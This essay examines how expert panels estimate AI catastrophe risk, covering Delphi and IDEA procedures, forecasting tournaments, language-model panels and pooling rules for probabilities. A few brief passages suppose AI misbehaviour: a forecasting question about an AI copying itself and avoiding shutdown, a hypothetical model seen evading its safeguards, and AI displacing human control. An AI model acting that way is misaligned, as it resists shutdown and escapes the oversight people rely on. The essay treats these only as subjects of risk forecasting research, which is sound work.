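Dread may raise experts' estimates of extinction even if they score well on frightening seeds, because worried experts may follow AI incidents closely and do well by knowing more. A break-in at a software company is also very different from human extinction. Organisers could use seeds closer to the real question, about events that would count as steps towards a catastrophe. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk look for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions bear more closely on the dispute than benchmark scores do, but some of the answers won't be known for years.

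Controlled experiments could supply other seed questions sooner. Researchers can ask experts to predict how much an AI system will help novices with one stage of a simulated cyberattack, then measure the result. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists who were unsure whether superforecasters could usefully estimate how much AI would help at such a stage. They also concluded that meaningful estimates require knowing both AI and the relevant field well, and that few people do. Even a few experimental seed questions would show which members of a panel of such people can judge a single step towards a catastrophe, but not which of them can judge the final step.

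## Does structured discussion correct distorted judgments or spread them?

Structured discussion lets experts revise their answers before they are combined, whereas weighting only adjusts how much each answer counts. If dread has led an expert to overlook a reassuring argument, a colleague can point it out. But a colleague who is more frightened and more persuasive than she is could distort her judgment further.

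### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the answers agree, where they differ and the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. The experts never have to meet, but three rounds typically take three to four months.

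IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant in which experts answer alone, look at one another's answers, discuss them, and answer alone again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the discussion as a way to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

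IDEA also has its own way of asking for a range, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses to reduce overconfidence. An expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. Suppose her range is 1% to 5%, her best guess is 2%, and she is 50% confident. To compare her range with those of colleagues who chose other confidence levels, an analyst can stretch each side in proportion to the change in confidence. Her 90% range would run from 0.2% (2 − 1 × 90/50) to 7.4% (2 + 3 × 90/50). If she had been only 40% confident, the lower limit would fall below zero, so stretching the range in log-odds is safer for small probabilities.

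In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, a small group meets with a trained facilitator to agree on a single probability distribution. Members first write down their own ranges, then reveal and discuss them. The distribution they agree on should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion. The facilitator draws the curve and points out what it implies, so that the group can correct it.

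### Which steps might limit the effect of feeling?

An expert who answers before hearing from the others can't be swayed by their alarm. Her own feelings still affect this first answer just as much, but the organisers can compare it with her later answer to see how far the discussion changed her view.

An expert who writes down her reasons may find that she has little more than a bad feeling, and her colleagues can check the reasons she does have. But people can also find reasons for a number they have already chosen. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label 1,862 written reasons, from human experts and from AI systems, for eleven patterns such as naming a technical obstacle or hedging. After they accounted for the panel and the question, these patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the answers. The categories are crude, so the reasons weren't necessarily empty, but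 two experts can evidently give similar reasons and very different numbers.

Delphi's anonymity removes the influence of rank and reputation, so it should ease the pressure on researchers to give the figure their colleagues expect. But it doesn't reduce the fear that an argument can cause. IDEA and SHELF give up much of the protection against social pressure when the experts start talking.

A private final answer lets someone who fell silent in the discussion keep her own opinion. Time between rounds also helps. The effect of smog on Chinese analysts' forecasts seemed to fade within weeks, so a bad mood in the first round of a slow Delphi study has probably lifted by the second. SHELF has no private final answer, so it depends more on a facilitator noticing when the loudest or most anxious person is swaying the group.

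None of these steps guarantees a better average. Let xᵢ be each expert's first answer in log-odds and m the average of these answers. After the discussion, each expert moves a fraction wᵢ of the distance from her answer to the average. The average of the new answers is then

m − Cov(w, x).

The covariance, Cov(w, x), is positive if experts with high answers yield more than experts with low ones. If everyone yields equally, it is zero and the average does not change, however closely the experts now agree.

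Suppose the evidence supports 2%, three calm experts say 2% and two frightened ones say 5.3%. Averaging their log-odds gives 3.0%. If only the frightened experts move halfway to that average, the result falls to 2.6%, and if only the calm experts do, it rises to 3.3%. Moving towards one another therefore reduces the effect of dread only if frightened people are more willing to move. A new argument could do more, because it can move everyone in the same direction, even on a panel whose members all share the same fear.

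### Do these procedures make answers more accurate?

The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people who never interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and about equal in two more. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, which rarely provoke fear.

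Murray and colleagues cite research by Anca Hanea and others in which discussion under IDEA improved accuracy, but they don't say by how much. Both procedures probably do better than a single round of answers when some participants know more than others, because people who know they are guessing have good reason to defer to others. Frightened people may not know their answers are too high, so they may be less likely to revise them.

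### How a group can spread alarm

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans, an effect called group polarisation. Mock jurors who lean towards a guilty verdict tend to become surer of it as they talk. This happens partly because most of the arguments people hear support the side the group already favours, and partly because people like to be at least as committed as their peers. A panel of worried AI safety researchers could therefore leave a discussion more worried, and a panel of sceptics more sceptical, without learning anything new about AI.

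Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, studied how messages about a dreaded risk change as people pass them on. Their 154 volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, formed 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy or of food additives, and wrote a message for the second person. The second read only that message and wrote another for the third, and so on through eight positions.

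In messages about nuclear energy, the more dreaded topic, 74% of statements were negative, compared with 65% in messages about food additives. Messages became significantly more negative as they passed along the nuclear chains but not the food chains. However, the difference between the two trends was not itself significant, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that dread makes messages turn negative faster. The volunteers' own risk ratings rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with similar increases for both topics. An earlier experiment, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, likewise found that messages lost content as people passed them on, while perceptions of risk grew.

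Jagiello and Hills also tested the obvious remedy of going back to the original articles. At the sixth position, they split each chain in two and gave the volunteer in one branch these articles along with the latest message. These volunteers distorted far fewer of the statements they received (20%, against 61% in the other branch). But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still much more negative than the messages at the start, and not significantly less negative than those from volunteers who hadn't seen the articles. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

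People who already knew more about the topic passed on fewer negative statements and changed their opinions less. This is encouraging for expert panels, although for nuclear energy alone the effect on what people passed on was not statistically significant. Delphi panellists also see the briefing and a summary of everyone's reasons, while the volunteers mostly saw one person's message. The summary is the weak point in Delphi, because a facilitator who condenses thirty sets of reasons into a page must choose what to leave out, much like a volunteer in the chain, and may well keep the most alarming parts. Organisers can reduce this risk by circulating the full reasons as well.

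### Two panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues have used IDEA with specialists in AI and cybersecurity. For the 2025 pilot they invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted and seven answered all the questions, in a two-hour online workshop that paid $200. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would successfully develop and deploy malware with an AI's help, and the organisers told them the chance was 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from a hacking benchmark, the experts assumed that this was the hardest task the AI could reliably solve. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

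The discussion seems to have corrected at least one plain mistake. On the easiest task, an expert who had answered 75% came down to 30%, close to everyone else. (Two participants later confirmed that they had misunderstood the question, and the team excluded their answers.)

On the fourth task, however, discussion brought the experts within each of two separate groups closer together but moved the groups further apart. In one group, three experts began at 40%, 55% and 60%, and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. In the other, two began at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. The difference between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The first group had decided that an AI able to solve such hard problems would help criminals a great deal. The second thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles would help only a little. On the second and third tasks,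 the difference between the groups shrank by a point or two, so discussion doesn't always have this effect, and five people is a very small sample. But if the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen a near-consensus and had no way of knowing that equally qualified people were reaching a different one.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covers a whole ransomware attack, from the number of criminals to the size of the ransom. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They answered privately, attended a workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered privately again. Each expert estimated about ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, about fifty estimates in all, and gave a range and reasons for each. The process took weeks or months, and Murray and colleagues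 estimate the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for a single type of attack.

Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the spread of the nine experts' answers fell by about a quarter between the rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55 on their measure. The true values are unknown, so nobody can say whether the answers also became more accurate. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were apparently about as certain when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

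Experts can reject false numbers they are shown. To check their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues asked one cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them with false values and invented reasons. He objected to all three. However, he had years of experience with the ordinary cyberattacks these figures described, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

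The need for small, facilitated groups limits how widely organisers can use such procedures. The pilot's designers kept their groups small because some members' opinions tend to go unused in groups of more than five. At five to a group, the 2,778 respondents to ESPAI's 2023 survey would have needed more than 550 facilitated discussions, and LEAP's first 339 experts would need 68.

### Four months of persuasion

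The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the largest test of whether discussion changes forecasts of catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because participants learn how accurate they were far too late. The XPT, which ran for four months in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, therefore also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Participants could also earn bonuses for predicting what others would forecast.

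The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts in the relevant field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, any cause | 20% | 9% |
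| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record doesn't settle which was right about the rest of the century.

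Most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters seems to come from a general difference in how people judge extreme risks, rather than from a special fear of AI among AI experts. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI, but the ratios for AI and nuclear war were similar. AI experts gave extinction from AI about 7.9 times the probability that superforecasters did. For extinction from nuclear war, the figures in the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* are 0.55% for experts on that subject and 0.074% for superforecasters, a ratio of 7.4. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. The difference in judging extreme risks could come from dread of all catastrophes or from different habits with small numbers.

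The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This may not support the lower figures, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low probabilities, those who gave high ones would have misjudged the others' forecasts for this reason alone. Karger and colleagues did find that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

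Several participants blamed the format for the lack of movement. In a comment under the same announcement, one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wished for calls instead of comment threads, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Anonymity protects people from social pressure, but it may also have given them little reason to engage. A commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

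### Eight weeks of argument between the worried and the sceptical

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes another attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The participants argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

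At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. In log-odds, the gap had shrunk by only 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so poor communication and lack of effort don't explain the remaining gap well. But the organisers had chosen participants for their strong disagreement, so a typical pair of experts might have converged more.

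One of the best short-term questions participants proposed for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 point.

An example with invented numbers shows why a good question can do so little to reduce disagreement. Suppose the concerned group gives this finding a 50% chance, and would raise its forecast from 20% to 23% if it happens and lower it to 17% if it doesn't. The sceptics give the finding a 20% chance, and would raise their forecast from 0.12% to 0.3% or lower it to 0.075%. Each group expects its own forecast to stay the same on average. If the real chance of the finding is 35%, halfway between their estimates, the concerned group's forecast falls on average to 19.1% and the sceptics'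 rises to 0.15%. The gap closes by about 0.9 points. A question can reduce disagreement only if people disagree about the answer and would change their minds because of it.

### Dread, worldview or thin evidence?

Karger and colleagues suspect that the XPT's participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Dread could produce the same pattern, because short-range questions, such as one about a benchmark score in 2024, are not frightening. Honest disagreement about the final steps to a catastrophe could also produce it.

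The later project provides better evidence against dread as the main cause. Both groups thought that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics). They also gave similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery (40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, a gap of only 0.4 in log-odds). If the concerned participants' figures were high simply because AI frightened them, their thousand-year figure should also have been far above the sceptics'. The groups disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. However, the thousand-year question included outcomes less frightening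 than extinction, so dread may still have raised the forecasts for 2100 somewhat.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed instead to the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

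Such differences can persist even among perfectly rational people when evidence is thin. Two people who agree on how strongly a new fact supports a catastrophe both add the same amount to their log-odds, so the gap between their log-odds stays the same. For example, evidence strong enough to take a sceptic from 0.12% to 50% would take a concerned participant from 20% to 99.5%. Karger and colleagues would still, reasonably, find the lack of movement puzzling in rational participants, because the opinions of well-informed colleagues should have had some influence.

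Different starting assumptions and weak evidence are enough to explain most of the disagreement, but feelings may have helped people choose those assumptions. Loyalty may matter too, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Neither project appears to have measured how frightened its participants were. A future project could measure this and check whether the most frightened participants are also the least willing to change their estimates. Organisers would then know whether discussion tends to raise or lower the average estimate.

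### Panels of language models

A panel of language models is much cheaper than a human one. Lorenz and Fritz had a single model play five invented experts, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst, while another copy of the model acted as the facilitator. Repeating Murray and colleagues' pilot with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $1.69 and took five minutes.

Nobody can check such a panel's answers about unobservable risks, so Lorenz and Fritz tested it on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores with descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. But the panellists' plausible ranges were often too narrow,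 containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

They also compared the panels with human experts in three earlier studies. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of the more worried of the two human groups, while the two groups were 17 points apart. For the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about half the human median. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Models and humans agreed most on questions close to known figures and least on distant extrapolations, which is where AI surveys most need help. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on the questions with known answers.

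In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the human panel, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, and disagreed less among themselves. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the models' stated reasons, which expressed more doubt that solving hacking puzzles would help real criminals. The calmer group of human experts in the pilot had made the same argument, so the gap may not be due to fear among the human experts.

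A language model could give biased answers about AI risk even without feeling anything, because it learned about the subject from what people wrote. Alarmed researchers get more coverage than calm ones, while enthusiasts and companies with products to sell write at length about the benefits. A model trained on this text could reproduce either slant. Its developer's later training, which teaches it what a sensible answer sounds like, could add another. The published tests asked about benchmark scores and ice sheets, which arouse much less dread than human extinction, so they can't show whether the models have picked up such a bias.

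Adding more invented experts played by the same model wouldn't remove that model's bias. On the ransomware questions, answers from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average at first, and by 0.5 points after the facilitator's summary. When different models played the same character, their answers differed by 4.8 points on average at first and were still 4.4 points apart after the summary. A panel of five characters played by one model is therefore closer to one respondent than to five, and agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

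Discussion can also lead the models to abandon a correct answer. In the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average among victims who pay. Four of Claude's five characters multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the facilitator reported an average of $254,000 and one notably high estimate, the fifth character cut its answer to $275,000 because its estimate was an outlier. GPT-5.1's only dissenter, in the same position, kept its answer and explained why the others were wrong. Human experts who feel exposed may give way as Claude's character did, even without dread.

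When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every character on both panels started within 6% of $550,000. Finding unclear wording before human experts see it may be the best use of these panels for now. An organiser could ask a model the same question a hundred times with a dry description and a hundred times with a frightening one for around $6, at about three cents an answer. A clear difference between the two sets of answers would be a warning that the frightening version might sway people too, but finding no difference would not show that people are immune.

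## Which way of combining answers is least distorted?

Organisers usually combine the experts' probabilities into one published figure, using a formula called a pooling rule. Four rules are common, and unlike performance weights, they don't require a record of how each expert did in the past. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle answer. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. For the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability to log-odds, takes the average L, and converts it back to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

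Suppose five experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%. Their log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −3.89, −2.94 and 0, which average −3.67, so the geometric mean of odds is about 2.5%, while the ordinary mean is 11.6%. The table also shows what happens when some of the answers change. The trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest answers.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 90% instead of 50% | Lowest answer is one in a million instead of 0.1% | Every answer rises by 1 in log-odds |
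|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 19.6% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 6.5% |

One expert's answer accounts for 86% of the original mean. The geometric mean of odds is much less sensitive to her answer, but an expert who says "one in a million" can lower it by a factor of four. How extreme these two answers are does not affect the median or the trimmed mean.

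None of the rules removes a shared bias, as the last column shows. The median and the geometric mean of odds rise by the full 1 in log-odds. The mean rises by only 0.56 because the 50% answer that dominates it has less room to rise. But if the evidence supports 2%, the mean was already much too high before the shift.

### What each rule assumes

The right rule for combining answers depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the mean is exactly right when each probability describes a different case and only one of the cases is real. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, the overall chance is 55%.

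Some disagreements about AI stem from different worldviews. In the eight-week project that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, largely for this reason. Someone who believes that one of the two worldviews is right, and thinks each equally likely, should take the mean, which is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds would give 1.7%. There is therefore a reasonable argument for using the mean, even though it is so sensitive to high answers.

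The geometric mean of odds suits experts who exaggerate. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exact for two experts who have separate evidence, start from 50%, and report log-odds twice as far from zero as their evidence justifies. Averaging the log-odds halves each one and adds the halves, which is the correct combination. It is also exact when both experts simply repeat the same evidence. The median and the trimmed mean make sense if the most extreme answers are mostly mistakes, such as misread questions, typing errors or one person's panic.

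### Results on settled questions

The best evidence on how pooling rules work comes from the Good Judgment Project, a four-year tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, divided the forecasters' errors into bias, noise and missing information, then examined which of these each rule reduced.

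For forecasts made by untrained individuals 30 days before the outcome, taking the mean removed noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. However, it also increased bias and discarded some information, which offset about 0.02 of that gain. Heavy trimming almost eliminated the extra bias, as did averaging on the probit scale, which stretches small and large probabilities much as log-odds do. Satopää and colleagues recommend the probit average over a trimmed mean because nobody has a principled way to choose how much to trim. For superforecasters, trimming made hardly any difference.

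Even the probit average didn't change the forecasters' own bias, and it improved accuracy entirely by reducing noise. This is direct evidence, though not from AI experts, that averaging doesn't remove an error most people share.

The mean adds a bias of its own because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. An expert whose evidence supports 2% can overestimate by up to 98 percentage points but underestimate by only two, so random errors push the mean towards 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) notes that this doesn't happen to the median or, arguably, to the average of the log-odds. If experts' answers scatter around 2% with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the mean will be about 3.1%. With a standard deviation of 2, it will be about 7.3%. Readers could easily mistake the higher figure for a sign that the experts are frightened, even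 if none of them are.

When the answers are close together, the rule for combining them hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system that produces ten forecasts for each question. The Brier scores were 0.1140 for their mean, 0.1142 for a trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median, all much better than for a single forecast picked at random. Human forecasts of AI catastrophe are much further apart, so this result may not apply to them.

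### The gap between mean and median in AI surveys

In ESPAI's 2023 wave, the median probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A newspaper could accurately report either as the average view of AI researchers. The lower half of the answers contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. Most of the rest came from the 47% of respondents who answered 10% or more, whose answers must have averaged at least 28%.

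Those high answers might reflect dread, good arguments or careless guesses. Ordinary disagreement is enough to produce the gap. If respondents' log-odds formed a bell curve centred on 5%, a standard deviation of about 2.4 would give a mean of 16.2%. The earlier estimates of mood's effect used a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is probably too low for real answers about extinction.

The size of the gap between mean and median is therefore not evidence for or against a shared bias. If fear had added 1 to every respondent's log-odds, the median without it would have been 1.9%, but the answers would have been just as far apart in log-odds.

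ESPAI's dates also depend on a mean, because Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Most researchers may have thought 10% was about right, but the average would be the same if one in eight had said 80% and everyone else had said zero. A minority with very short timelines can therefore determine when the average first reaches 10%, and if excitement about recent news has affected that minority, it will distort the early dates most.

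Forecasts in the XPT were even more scattered. Among its superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields, the 5th percentile forecast for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. Suppose that on a panel of twenty, one person answers one in a million, one answers 37% and the other eighteen answer 1%. The mean is 2.8%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.8%. The 37% answer nearly triples the mean, and the one-in-a-million answer barely changes it.

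The percentiles for the XPT leave out seven people who answered exactly 0%. Such answers are a problem for the geometric mean of odds because 0% has no finite log-odds. Under the convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a single answer of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0% unless somebody else answers 100%. Satopää and colleagues instead replaced 0% with 1%, which is harmless for most geopolitical questions but much higher than some estimates of extinction risk. If the lowest of the five experts in the table had answered 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be 3.9% with a replacement of 1% and 2.2% with a replacement of 0.05%, but the median would be 2% in both cases.

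For a single published figure on AI catastrophe, the median is probably the safest choice. A few frightened or dismissive people can't move it far, and it needs no special treatment of zeros. It can jump when people answer in round numbers, though, as it did in ESPAI. The geometric mean of odds is a useful second figure because it responds when many people change their answers slightly. Neither figure alone shows how much the experts disagree.

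### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

Extremising moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1. This partly corrects the mean's pull towards 50%. It also reflects that forecasters who know different things should be more confident together than any of them is alone.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, their combined answer should still be 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the same coin and both flips landed heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in both situations, so the analyst has to know where their information came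 from.

Extremising has worked well on geopolitical questions. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, analysed 462 events from the Good Judgment Project, with an average of about 500 forecasters per event. The plain mean had an average Brier score of 0.098. Extremising it, with settings learned from other events in the same data, reduced the score to 0.061. The log-odds had to be multiplied by about three.

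The same treatment would turn ESPAI's median of 5% into about 1 in 6,900. Such a reduction would make sense only if the researchers had largely separate evidence, all of it reassuring. But they read many of the same papers and benchmark results, and LEAP gives all its panellists the same background data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked from separate information. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because the members have shared what they know and their forecasts have already converged.

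For rare events, extremising can also push in the wrong direction. Fifty per cent is a sensible starting point only if the event seemed as likely as not before anyone looked at the evidence. Let π be the probability from which two experts both started, and let o₁ and o₂ be the odds they reached after seeing separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues give the correct combination as

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

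Suppose two experts both started with a 1% probability of extinction and, for unrelated reasons, raised it to 2%. Their combined probability should be 4.0%, since each has found a reason to worry that the other lacks. An analyst who assumes that they started at 50% will get 0.04%, a hundred times less. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a proof by Neyman and Roughgarden that moving an average away from the experts' starting point can guarantee better results than averaging alone, provided that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. But nobody knows whether AI experts share a starting point for extinction, or what it would be.

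Extremising, which moves forecasts away from 50%, can't reliably correct for dread. It reduced bias in the Good Judgment Project because individual forecasts were too close to 50%. If dread had raised an estimate from 2% to 5.3%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.35 would bring it back to 2%, but the same adjustment would also lower a 5.3% estimate that the evidence fully supported to 2%.

### When the extreme answer is the informed one

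The median limits the influence of frightened experts, but it also limits the influence of an expert who has better evidence than the rest. Suppose the expert who said 50% in the first example has tested an unreleased model and watched it evade its safeguards, while the other four have only read about older models. The median is 2% whether she says 6%, 50% or 99%, so it discards most of what she knows. Organisers who see only her number can't tell whether she has better evidence or has panicked.

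Powell and colleagues found that unusual minorities often did know something. They measured how lopsided the forecasts for each event were, beyond what the limits of 0% and 100% would cause. A long tail of high answers suggests a minority who think the event much likelier than most people do. Their rule is

pooled log-odds = a + b × (log-odds of the mean) + c × ∛(excess skewness).

They estimated a, b and c from events whose outcomes they knew. The result moves towards the minority when c is positive and away from it when c is negative. For the geopolitical events, c was positive, and the adjustment reduced the Brier score from 0.061 to 0.046. The pooled forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 95% of events, compared with 91% without the adjustment. On 500 general knowledge statements, the Brier score fell by less, from 0.107 to 0.098. Powell and colleagues suggest that decisive pieces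 of information are often hard to find, so only a few people have them.

This is a serious argument against discarding the high answers in ESPAI or the XPT. Some of the researchers who give them may know about unpublished results or have thought about the problem for years. But the sceptics who say "one in a million" are also a minority, and they may have noticed a flaw in the arguments that others missed. Powell and colleagues could use past outcomes to judge how much to trust unusual minorities. There are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe, and a record from geopolitics may not apply to a subject where the minority could simply be more afraid.

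The general knowledge data also show how to correct a shared bias when the answers are known. Half of the statements were true, but the mean forecast was above 50% for about three-quarters of the full set, perhaps because false statements full of technical terms sounded convincing. The fitted value of a was negative, which lowered all the pooled forecasts. A survey could correct for shared dread in the same way if it had enough resolved questions that aroused as much dread as extinction does.

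### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers divide accurate forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can therefore score a forecast about the year 2100 as soon as both teams have answered, without waiting for the outcome.

The method relies on each team expecting the other to try to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the most accurate answer is then the natural one for both teams to settle on. But two teams could also score well by agreeing on a number in advance, or by both choosing an obvious one such as 5% without much thought. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues say that the rules must make such strategies impractical or unattractive. They also propose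 asking a reciprocal question alongside every long-range one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This suggests that people can work as hard when they expect a reciprocal score as when they expect to be scored against real outcomes, but it doesn't show that the method removes a bias that both teams share.

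Suppose the evidence supports a 2% risk, but the same alarming news has led both teams to say 5.3%. Each team predicts the other's median exactly, so both get the best possible score. A calm member who believes 2% but knows that her colleagues are frightened will score better if she also answers 5.3%, so the method rewards her for repeating their error. Random assignment can't prevent this, because it makes the teams alike in mood as well as in skill. Choosing the second team from another profession would help only if its members didn't share the fear, and even then they would score better by predicting the frightened team's answer than by giving their own.

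The surprisingly popular rule also uses predictions about other people, but it looks for answers that people underestimate. Respondents answer a question and predict how everyone else will answer it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Take the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and suppose that 60% wrongly say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40% know that it is Harrisburg, but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

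0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%.

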